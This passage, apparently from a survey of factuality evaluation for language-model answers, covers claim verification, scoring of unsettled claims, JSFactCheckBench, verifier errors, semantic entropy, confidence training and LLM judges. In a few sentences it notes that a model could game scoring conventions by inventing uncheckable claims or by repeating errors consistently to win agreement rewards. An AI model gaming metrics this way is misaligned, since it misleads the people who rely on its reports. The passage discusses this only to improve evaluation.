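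The rule prevents one kind of error but doesn't show whether the search was good enough. To find out, an evaluator can take about 50 claims that the verifier marked as unsupported and have someone look for evidence by hand, opening full pages and PDFs. If many of the claims turn out to be true, the evaluator can then check whether the verifier received the supporting passages. If a passage was missing, the search or the choice of passages was at fault. If it was there, the verifier misread it or applied too strict a standard.

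This check misses the opposite error, so the evaluator also needs claims that are false but close to the truth. These are easy to make by changing one detail in well-supported claims, such as a date, a condition or the strength of a finding, as Huang and colleagues did with the Duolingo study. A verifier that accepts many of them is probably matching topics instead of checking facts. Both tests are much easier if the system saves its queries, the pages it opened and the passages it showed the verifier, because the same search may return different results a week later.

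## Handling claims that the evidence does not settle

Some claims stay unsettled no matter how careful the search, so the evaluator has to decide how to score them, and this choice can change the result substantially. When Song and colleagues' annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Factual precision is 55% (176 out of 320) if the evaluator counts the inconclusive claims as wrong, and 95% (176 out of 185) if the evaluator drops them.

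### Why claims stay unsettled

Sometimes no public record exists, as with a remark Curie made to a friend. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the baseball player Ohtani was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994. A hospital may have recorded the time, but a fact-checker is unlikely to find it online.

In other cases the evidence exists, but the system missed it or looked in the wrong place. Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported, and precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers.

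A claim can also be too vague to check. One example from Song and colleagues is the claim that a systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019, which doesn't identify the review. If the answer named the review elsewhere, the extractor left the name out and can restore it. Otherwise, the vagueness comes from the model's answer.

Evidence often fails to settle a claim because the claim leaves out a time or place. For example, "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true in January and false in June. The evaluator can usually fix this by adding the date of the answer, and the country if the question implies one.

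Finally, sources can conflict. This explained only 7 of the 135 inconclusive claims in Song and colleagues' sample, but it calls for different treatment. If good sources disagree, a careful answer would mention the disagreement, so stating one side as fact is a mistake that an evaluator can identify. Many labels don't distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. *ElementCheck*, for example, uses "not enough evidence" both when sources conflict and when they don't cover part of a claim.

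A verifier is more useful if it records why it could not settle each claim. Many missing pages suggest that the search needs work, while many vague claims suggest a problem with the extractor or the model under test.

### When silence counts as evidence

*LLMpedia* lets a verifier refute a claim only with an explicitly incompatible statement. This rule has an exception when a source is a complete list. For example, the official list of Nobel laureates names every winner, so Curie's absence from the literature section refutes the claim that she won that prize, even though the list contains no statement that she didn't.

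Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state the condition precisely. Let S(q) be everything the question asks about and S(E) everything the evidence covers. A missing entry justifies the answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E)

which means that the evidence covers the whole question. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a 2024 conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If a complete index of the conference has no such title, the answer is no. If the evidence is the top 20 search results, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown, even if the titles on display are exactly the same.

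Min, Edemacu and colleagues tested whether models can tell if a source covers the whole question. They wrote 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair had the same question and the same facts, but only one had a complete source. They also made 533 sets of examples from real conference proceedings and drug labels. Models from three families often treated a partial source as complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when the source was complete.

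Search results are almost always partial, so they rarely settle a claim that something did not happen. Niwa and colleagues have annotators mark such a claim as supported if the pages they see don't mention the event. For example, a claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced an early start to extreme heat is supported if none of the pages mentions an announcement. Ten web pages can't prove that there was no announcement, so without some such rule a checker could hardly ever confirm the claim. The rule seems reasonable for public announcements, which would probably leave a trace on an official site or in a newspaper, but much less so for private or obscure events.

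### What each convention assumes

The table applies the main conventions to Song and colleagues' 320 claims.

| Treatment of the 135 unsettled claims | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 176 / 320 | 55% |
| Give each a quarter of a point | (176 + 33.75) / 320 | 66% |
| Give each half a point | (176 + 67.5) / 320 | 76% |
| Drop them | 176 / 185 | 95% |

One way to compare these is to ask what share of the unsettled claims each convention treats as true. If r is that share, then

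estimated accuracy = (supported + r × unsettled) / all claims

Counting unsettled claims as wrong assumes that r, the share of them that are true, is 0. Dropping them gives the same result as setting r to 95%, the share of supported claims among those with a clear verdict. Both values are probably wrong. FActScore reports web support for 3 of 30 claims that Wikipedia had not supported, which would put r at 10% or more for that sample.

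Some claims also look unsettled only because the verifier made a mistake. Two members of Amatya's team labeled 300 claims without seeing VERISCORE's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VERISCORE was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates held for the biographies written by the team's base model, correcting for the errors would raise the model's score from 35% to about 57%.

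The case for counting unsettled claims as wrong is that the model could have left them out. Readers have little reason to rely on a statement they can't confirm, especially in medicine or law, so it is fair to require evidence for every claim. This rule is also hard to exploit, because inventing details that nobody can check lowers the score.

However, it penalizes true statements about obscure subjects. *LLMpedia* shows how large this effect might be. The project had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, beginning with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. For subjects two links from Bush, Wikipedia supported 85% of the claims and left 14% unsettled. For subjects six links away, it supported 56% and left 43% unsettled. It contradicted about 1% of the claims at both distances. These figures cover only subjects with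 a Wikipedia page, and about half of all the subjects six links away had none.

*LLMpedia* attributes this to a lack of evidence about obscure subjects, not a higher rate of false claims. That may be partly true, but the figures don't establish it. A false statement about a minor engineer is hard to contradict if no source discusses that part of the engineer's life, so the contradicted share could stay at 1% even if many more of the unsettled claims were false.

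The same uncertainty weakens the case for dropping unsettled claims. Dropping them avoids counting gaps in Wikipedia as a model's errors, and it makes sense if the purpose is to measure how often a model's claims conflict with known facts. But a model can then score higher by replacing errors with claims nobody can test, such as invented private remarks, much as it can pass a strict filter by writing vaguely. Training a model on this score might lead it to invent more of them.

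The choice can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each make 100 claims:

| | Supported | Contradicted | Unsettled | Unsettled counted as wrong | Unsettled dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 92% |
| Model B | 75 | 15 | 10 | 75% | 83% |

Model B has more confirmed facts than Model A, but also three times as many known errors. Which model is better depends on what Model A's remaining 35 claims are like, which neither percentage shows.

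Partial credit is a compromise. *Nomad* (2026), which scores reports against their cited sources, gives 0.25 points to a claim if the checker can't retrieve any of the cited content, on the grounds that a missing source is not a contradiction. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use a half penalty to find prompts that lead models into errors:

hallucination score = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(checkable statements)

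An undecidable statement may be accurate but lack context, be out of date, or combine real facts in a plausible way that no source confirms. The score adds the number of unsupported statements to 0.5 times the number of undecidable ones, then divides by the square root of the number of checkable statements. The 0.5 weight comes from a manual analysis. An answer with 16 checkable statements, of which 2 are unsupported and 4 undecidable, scores (2 + 0.5 × 4) / √16 = 1. An answer four times as long with the same proportions scores 2, so this formula is better suited to finding difficult prompts than to comparing answers of different lengths.

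Partial credit can give the same score to answers that differ in ways a reader would probably care about. If each unsettled claim earns half a point, ten unsettled claims score the same as five supported and five contradicted ones.

Reporting the three shares separately avoids this. It also gives a range for the true accuracy, assuming that the verdicts are right. For Song and colleagues' claims, accuracy would be 55% if every unsettled claim were false and 97% if every one were true. The range is wide because the evidence was limited. However, three labels are harder to assign than two. Song and colleagues tried a three-way prompt and got worse results, which was another reason to merge the labels.

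An evaluator can also search again before applying any of these conventions. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' system refines its query for up to five rounds, and *ElementCheck* rechecks only the unsettled parts of a sentence. Searching again helps when the first search missed something, but not when a claim is vague or no record exists. It also gives the verifier more chances to accept a false claim. If the verifier accepts 5% of false claims in each round, and the rounds are independent, it will accept about 23% of them after five rounds. Evaluators should therefore test the whole procedure, not just one round, on claims they know to be false.

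For most purposes, the best default is to publish all three shares and, if a single number is necessary, to calculate precision by counting unsettled claims as wrong. Applying the hand check from the previous section to the unsettled claims would give a rough value for r, which is more informative than choosing a fixed amount of partial credit in advance.

### Fixing the date and the sources

The number of unsettled claims depends on when people look for evidence and which sources they accept. Most benchmarks leave at least one of these unspecified. Niwa and colleagues built JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark released in October 2026, to specify both.

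They took 85 questions based on misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Each question went to two models drawn at random from a pool of eleven, and a language model split the 170 answers into claims. Three professional annotators then labeled every claim. The benchmark contains 1,913 claims:

| Label | Claims | Share | Claims that directly answer the question |
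|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% | 250 |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% | 70 |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% | 140 |
| Unevaluable | 175 | 9.1% | 23 |

"Unevaluable" is the label for a statement that cannot be checked. For example, the claim that Japan spends "a large budget" on scholarships for foreign students gets this label, but it would be checkable if it gave the figure of 22.2 billion yen.

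Without the unevaluable statements, 53% of the claims are supported if unsettled claims count as wrong, and 79% if those claims are dropped. The gap is 25 percentage points, compared with 40 for Song and colleagues' claims, because the Japanese annotators refuted a much larger share. The questions came from misinformation, which probably led to more errors, and the annotators could read whole pages instead of snippets. Unsettled claims made up about 30% of the checkable claims that directly answered a question, the same share as for supplementary claims.

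Every label holds for a stated reference date, which is the day the evidence was collected unless the claim gives a time. The date matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change. The claim that an ambulance normally costs money was false in Japan on February 15, 2026, and that label will remain correct for that date even if the country later introduces a charge. A verifier also needs the date. When Niwa and colleagues added it to the prompt, the results changed significantly for three of the six models they tested. An evaluator who wants to use the benchmark to test answers about the present still needs to update the labels.

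For evidence, annotators could use only pages from 1,397 approved domains. The list includes:

- domain types that the Japanese registry gives only to verified organizations, such as government bodies, universities and companies
- 73 members of the national newspaper association
- 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- 322 sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice on pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections

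Niwa and colleagues left out two fact-checking sites whose articles might already contain the verdict. They also excluded blogging services, where it is often unclear who is responsible for the text.

An approved list of sources makes the labels easier to reproduce, because an annotator can't settle a claim with whatever page comes up. But a trusted domain can still contain a poor page, and a company's own site may be a biased source about its products. The list also excludes foreign newspapers and specialists' blogs that could settle some of the remaining claims. Evaluators in other countries would need to build their own lists.

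For each claim, the researchers ran one search, took the top 30 results and kept up to ten from approved domains. They kept an average of 9.4 pages per claim, and only two claims had none. So when annotators labeled a claim unsettled, they nearly always had pages to read but couldn't find an answer in them.

A more thorough search would probably have settled some of the 559 unsettled claims. The search excluded PDF files because long documents would have taken too much time, but government statistics and scientific papers are often PDFs. Annotators also couldn't use pages behind a paywall or follow links to other pages.

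When the three annotators' labels were combined, a verdict backed by evidence overrode "not enough information". If one annotator found a passage that refuted a claim and the other two found nothing, the claim counted as refuted. A majority vote would have ignored that passage. However, this rule also means that a single annotator who misreads a passage can decide the label alone. If some annotators chose "supported" and others "refuted", the majority decided, so the benchmark has no separate label for conflicting sources.

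Two more annotators relabeled 50 claims, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them. But they worked from the passage used in the original judgment. An unsettled claim has no such passage, so the check gives little evidence about whether more searching would have settled it.

The work cost about $7.50 per claim and took 294 hours in total. At that price, labeling 23 claims from one typical long answer would cost about $170. Most evaluators will have to rely on automatic verdicts and use human labels only for a sample.

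Automatic verdicts on a claim can depend on what other text the model is given. Niwa and colleagues gave each model a claim, first with the passage that decided the label and then with up to ten pages to choose from. The six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 with the passage and between 0.46 and 0.71 with the pages, where 1 is perfect. Adding the question and the full answer for context made the four small open models much worse. One of them marked 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, apparently because it treated the answer as evidence for the claims taken from it. The two commercial models were much less affected.

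### Separating search errors from judgment errors

A verifier can wrongly call a claim unsettled even when it has all the evidence it needs. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence from the search to the final verdict to find where mistakes occurred. They used 193 claims from the Wikipedia-based dataset FEVER and its successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset drawn from fact-checking articles. The main verifier was a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

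At first, the system searched only small collections of evidence that the datasets' annotators had selected. This made the search easy, and a single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

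On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the system answered "not enough information" 30 times, and only six of those answers matched the reference label. Annotators had marked 19 of the other 24 claims as refuted. The low match rate is partly due to the dataset, since only seven claims had the reference label "not enough information". The system gave that answer for six of those seven, but also for 24 of the other 93. If 30% of the claims had been unsettled, as is roughly the case in JSFactCheckBench, the same error rates would make about 59% of these verdicts correct. This estimate is rough because the dataset has only seven such claims.

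Of the 33 wrong verdicts with complete evidence, the model itself declined to decide in 15 cases. In the other 18, it reached a clear verdict but a program replaced it with "not enough information". The program applied four rules:

- A supported or refuted verdict needs at least one passage that the model has marked as pointing the same way.
- The evidence must cover everything in a supported claim.
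- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- If the claim seems to report what someone said, a second check must confirm the speaker, the statement and the time.

With these rules, the number of correct verdicts on the Wikipedia claims rose from 80 to 81 for FEVER and stayed at 69 for FEVER 2.0. On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

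The likely reason is that people wrote FEVER's claims from Wikipedia's text, so one sentence there often states or contradicts the whole claim. A rule that requires such a sentence is then easy to satisfy. Real-world claims more often require an inference. The evidence may show that a story began on a satirical website, which is good reason to reject it, although no source says that the event never happened. The verifier may have to divide one figure by another to check a percentage. Sometimes two passages support a claim only when combined.

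Real-world claims are also far more likely to report what someone said, and the rule for such claims caused most of the damage. It withdrew ten verdicts across the three datasets, seven of them correct. One claim said that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" as of March 11, 2020. The model correctly rejected it, based on a passage reporting no confirmed cases on that date. But the word "declared" triggered the check for reported speech, which withdrew the verdict. Another claim triggered the check because the program mistook the noun "states" for a verb.

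These are faults in particular rules, and strict rules can also help. The rule on conflicting passages changed five wrong verdicts and corrected three of them. Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend removing such checks, because a verdict is of little use to a reader if no passage supports it. They suggest recording the verdict before and after the rules are applied, which shows the errors each rule introduces.

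Some of the lost verdicts could easily be recovered by taking the verdict from the model's marks on the passages. In five cases, the model's reasoning and marks showed that a claim was false, but it wrote "supported" as the verdict. The program detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Using the marks instead would have given the right label all five times. The same kind of contradiction occurred 27 times in a test of ten models, and this repair would have worked in 19 of those cases.

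Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the test with all of Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, large collections of archived web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An agent that planned its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one, but showed no clear gain. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, a difference that could be due to chance.

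With all of Wikipedia available, the system also made the opposite error. It correctly labeled only 14 of the 65 unsettled Wikipedia claims, down from 49 when the collections were small, and called nearly all the others supported or refuted. The researchers didn't check whether it had found good evidence that FEVER's annotators had missed, so some of FEVER's labels may be wrong.

Verifiers show a similar weakness on legal claims. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark of claims checked against court decisions, Llama 3.3 70B was right 81% of the time overall but accepted 49% of the claims that were absent from the decision. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted about 1% of contradicted claims but almost 10% of absent ones. A verifier can therefore be good at spotting contradictions and still accept claims that the evidence does not address, so a test set needs plenty of claims that its sources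 neither support nor contradict.

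## Judging claims without outside evidence

When a search finds nothing, or an evaluator can't search, the evaluator can only examine the model that wrote the answer. One way is to give the model the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and compare the answers. Most of the answers will probably agree on a fact that appeared in many of the model's training documents, but if the model is guessing, they tend to differ. Disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt a claim, even when no source contradicts it.

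*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied this idea to 238 Wikipedia-style articles by GPT-3. The researchers generated 20 more versions of each article and measured how well those versions supported each sentence of the original. On 1,908 hand-labeled sentences, this measure identified errors better than the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words. The method also works with chatbots that don't reveal such probabilities.

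### Scoring one claim at a time

Later methods usually score claims instead of whole sentences. The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the original answer and generate five to ten more from the same prompt.
2. Extract the claims from the original answer and make each one understandable alone.
3. Test whether each new answer entails each claim.
4. Use the share of new answers that entail a claim as its confidence score.

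If all ten new answers about Marie Curie mention the 1911 chemistry prize, that claim scores 1.0. If only one mentions the private remark to a friend, the remark scores 0.1. An answer has to entail the claim, but the claim doesn't have to entail the answer, since the answer may contain much more.

However, an answer can fail to entail a claim by contradicting it or by leaving it out. Curie received the Albert Medal in 1910, but most short biographies would omit it. If one answer in ten mentions the medal, this true claim scores 0.1, the same as an invented award that one answer in ten mentions.

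### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how widely a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. Suppose a model answers "When did Curie first win a Nobel Prize?" ten times, each time in different words. Seven answers give the correct year, 1903, two give 1911 and one gives 1905.

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. An outcome with probability p has a "surprise" of −ln p, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise:

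H = −Σ p ln p

If a program treats the ten answers as ten different strings, each has a probability of 1/10, and H = ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. H would be the same if all ten gave 1903 in different words, so it doesn't measure whether the model is consistent about the year.

Semantic entropy first adds up the probabilities of all the answers s that share a meaning c:

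p(c) = Σ p(s), over all answers s in group c

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), over all groups c

If the model's probabilities aren't available, p(c) is simply the share of answers in the group. In the example, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten answers that all gave 1903 would have an entropy of 0, while ten answers that each gave a different year would have an entropy of 2.30. Equivalent wordings must be merged before entropy can be used to distinguish these cases.

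To form the groups, a language model checks whether two answers entail each other in the context of the question. As an answer to this question, "1903" means the same as "Curie first won in 1903," though it is not a statement on its own. The two-way test can be too strict. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

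Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on short answers, using 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping.

Long answers need another step, because one biography may cover a person's career and another their family. The researchers took 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and had a model turn each claim into questions. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

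### Comparing the methods on long answers

In February 2026, Bouchard and colleagues compared four families of methods on answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 500 biography prompts and 400 questions about science and geography, and generated ten extra answers to each.

The first family of methods tests claims directly against the new answers, as in the procedure above. The second turns claims into questions. The third builds a graph that links every distinct claim to the answers that entail it, and gives high scores to central claims. The fourth also splits the new answers and looks for the closest match to each original unit. The researchers ran the fourth only on sentences, because matching claims would have taken about 6,250 comparisons per prompt.

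The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method. The number of extra model calls is for an answer with 25 claims.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
| Claims turned into questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

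The simplest method did about as well as the graph method and used much less compute. Using three extra answers instead of one raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but using more than five added less than 0.01. Scoring whole sentences did worse, with an AUROC of at most 0.72.

Questions did badly partly because many have several correct answers, like the one about Samuel Oboh's job in the FActScore experiments, so a model's answers can vary without any being wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had split biographies into larger units, which may explain their better results. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) also question the model about its claims, but they combine agreement between answers with a check of whether each answer is consistent with itself.

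Measuring agreement by counting only the answers that entail a claim worked better than counting all answers that don't contradict it, even though the stricter rule lowers a claim's score when other answers omit it. This may be because details a model rarely mentions are more often wrong.

The scores can also be used to remove claims from an answer. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. This implies that about 54% of the dropped claims were correct, so the filter removed more true claims than false ones.

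These results depend on labels from a language model that compared each claim with one Wikipedia article. A true but obscure fact may be missing from both the article and the extra answers. When a method gives such a fact a low score, it seems to have caught an error, which probably makes the methods look somewhat better than they are.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids faulty labels by using tasks with a single correct output, such as multiplying matrices. It tests over 50 models, mostly using the probabilities they assigned to their own output. Within a single answer, AUROC for the smallest units was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. A method can therefore separate easy prompts from hard ones and still be poor at locating the error in an answer. The same weakness could affect factual writing,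 although that is a different task.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily improve confidence scores. Amit and colleagues compared otherwise identical models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning raised precision by 78% but lowered AUROC by 23%. The reasoning models made fewer errors, but their confidence scores were less useful for identifying those errors.

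In April 2026, Liu and Wang presented CURE, a method that trains a model to judge its confidence in each claim as it reasons. The model thinks about the question, lists its claims and gives each a number between 0 and 1. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples. VERISCORE checks the claims in these examples against search results, and a larger model corrects the confidence figures to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Further training rewards claims that are relevant and checkable.
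2. The model sees pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence figures, and learns to prefer the version that fits the evidence.
3. The model earns a reward for correct claims. This reward doesn't affect the confidence figures, so the model can't raise it by sounding more certain.

In the third stage, each claim scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, minus a fixed penalty of 0.6. Adding a claim therefore raises the total score on average only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being correct.

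The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. L2RF is an earlier training method that rewards factual precision, detail and relevance but doesn't train confidence. The original model's AUROC comes from its word probabilities.

| Prompts | Correct claims, L2RF | Correct claims, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
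| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Liu and Wang report a 39.9% gain over L2RF on biographies, which is a relative increase equal to 18.8 percentage points. CURE's confidence figures were no better than the original model's on biographies, and at an AUROC of 0.67, many errors still get high confidence.

Separating the stages mainly improved the confidence estimates. When the researchers rewarded correctness and good confidence estimates together, accuracy on FactBench was almost as high, at 83.9%, but about 95% of the confidence estimates were above 0.9. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in mathematics and coding, where stated confidence clusters around a few values whether the answers are right or wrong, even after training meant to prevent this.

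CURE produces its confidence figures without search, but its training depends on outside evidence because VERISCORE supplied the training labels. VERISCORE also graded the final results. It often rejects true claims, so CURE may have learned to assign low confidence to facts that are hard to find in search snippets. The comparison with L2RF is also uneven, because CURE lists its own claims while VERISCORE extracted the other models' claims.

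### Errors that every answer repeats

Agreement measures a model's consistency, not its accuracy. If a model learned a common misconception from its training data, all ten answers may repeat it, giving the false claim a perfect score. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and found that it separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (0.58).

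*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on trivia and science questions and looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra attempts. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for the repeated ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because a repeated error has almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less reliable.

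Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this pattern holds for newer models, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an extreme case on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The most consistent leading model in the study gave strongly consistent answers in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

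Generating more answers is unlikely to help. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) traces agreement on wrong answers in five open models to a stable preference for a particular answer to each question. More answers would only measure that preference more precisely.

A second model can help more, because different models often repeat different errors. When one Qwen model kept making the same mistake on a question, a larger Llama model also made that mistake consistently only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the internal states of both the original model and a second one. For repeated errors, AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93 with both models, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 with the original model alone. But the classifier needs labeled examples, and two models trained on the same misconception can still both repeat it.

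### Choosing what to check

Agreement scores are most useful for deciding which claims people should check first. In the Gemini biographies, about 46 of every 100 claims in the lower-scoring half were wrong, compared with 28 of every 100 in a random sample, so a reviewer who starts with the lower-scoring half finds more errors in the same time. How much a better ranking helps depends on how many claims the reviewer can check. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026), which used a different kind of confidence score for facts extracted from documents, found no significant gain when reviewers could check only 10% of the facts, because a simpler ranking had already filled almost all of that 10% with errors.

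The scores can also be used to choose which claims to search for automatically. *EAVer* and FaStFact already do this with a model's confidence, and agreement between answers could serve the same purpose. This would miss false claims with high scores, so the evaluator should still search for a random share of the high-scoring claims.

Agreement among answers can't establish whether a claim is supported or contradicted. Even if all ten answers mention Curie's remark to a friend, the claim remains unsettled until someone finds a source. Bouchard and colleagues found that the scores ranked claims fairly well but rarely matched the actual share of correct claims. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right, and the average score isn't an estimate of factual precision. Turning scores into a guarantee about errors requires labeled data for each type of question. *Adaptive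 Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) used 300 long answers in each of eight categories.

Comparing models by how often each one repeats the same answer is especially misleading, because a model that gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten scores higher than one that gives the right date eight times. Rewarding this agreement during training carries a similar risk, since a model could earn the reward by repeating its errors more consistently.

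## Recognising a correct fact in different words or at a different level of detail

To compare an answer with a reference answer or a list of expected facts, an evaluator has to decide whether two differently worded texts state the same fact. A mistake at this step can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, even if the reference is perfect.

The simplest automatic method counts shared words. After removing punctuation and articles such as "the", it calculates

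word-overlap F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry", which has seven words, ignoring articles here and below. The paraphrase "The Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1911 went to Marie Curie" has ten words and shares six with the reference, so its word-overlap score (F1) is 12/17, or 71%. The false sentence "Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics" also shares six words but has only seven, so it scores 12/14, or 86%.

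Short answers can fare even worse. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, discuss a question about which states once ruled Silesia, in central Europe. "The early Polish state" and "Poland" mean the same thing as answers to that question, but they share no words, so they score zero.

Listing several wordings of each answer helps only partly. On their test set, Saparina and Lapata compared each reply with three reference answers and kept the best score. A large Qwen model still scored higher on word overlap than a version that reasons before answering, 55% to 48%. When a language model judged the meaning instead, the reasoning version covered slightly more of the reference answers, 66% compared with 63%.

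A better test, which semantic entropy uses to group answers, treats two wordings as semantically equivalent if each entails the other. By this test, "Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" is equivalent to its paraphrase but not to the sentence about physics.

Entailment often holds in only one direction. If Curie first won a Nobel Prize in 1903, then she won it in the early 1900s, but "the early 1900s" could also mean 1902 or 1905. The table compares four possible answers with the reference "1903".

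| Answer | Does it entail "1903"? | Does "1903" entail it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was in 1903" | Yes | Yes | Same fact |
| "December 1903" | Yes | No | Covers the reference, but the month needs its own check |
| "The early 1900s" | No | Yes | True but less precise |
| "1911" | No | No | Wrong |

An evaluator who requires the answer and the reference to entail each other will accept only the first answer. The answer only has to entail the reference if the evaluator is measuring whether it contains a fact, so "December 1903" is also accepted. If the evaluator is measuring whether the answer is true, the reference must entail the answer instead, which allows "the early 1900s".

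An answer can fail in both directions and still be correct, as Samuel Oboh's two correct job titles show. If a question has several right answers, the reference has to list them all.

### Using a language model as the judge

Most evaluators now use an LLM judge, which receives the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer matches the reference. The judge needs the question because "Poland" and "the early Polish state" would not be equivalent in an article about the present. It also needs some outside knowledge, such as where the Barbican Centre is, to recognise that "the Barbican Centre" entails "London".

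Judges differ in how much rewording they accept. Saparina and Lapata used a judge with 4 billion parameters and compared it with one almost 60 times as large. The two differed in accuracy by only 1.4% on average, but the smaller one was usually stricter and tended to reject less obvious rewordings. A model that answers in an unusual style could therefore lose points without making more mistakes.

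Even a perfect judge can't correct for a faulty answer key if it must follow that key. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the facts about English and Kiswahili that teachers need for early reading lessons. One question asks for the Swahili term for the negated form of a verb, which is "ukanusho". The judges could ignore differences in capital letters, hyphens and spaces but could not accept synonyms. This rule is sensible for questions about terminology, as long as the key lists every correct term.

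During development, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the answer key. When a native speaker reviewed the Kiswahili questions, most of the edits added correct answers to the key.

Using several judges would not have revealed the problem. The benchmark takes the majority verdict of three judges from different companies, and all three agreed on 97% of the short answers in Kiswahili and 92% in English. But they all used the same answer key, so they would all have rejected the missing synonym. Having a person read the most common rejected answers is more useful. A person needs to check them because a common answer may still be wrong.

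### Answers at different levels of detail

A judge also needs a rule for answers that are correct but less precise than the reference. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) defines granularity as the level of abstraction at which a text refers to something. For example, a writer can correctly say that the skateboarder Tony Hawk was born in San Diego, in California or in the United States.

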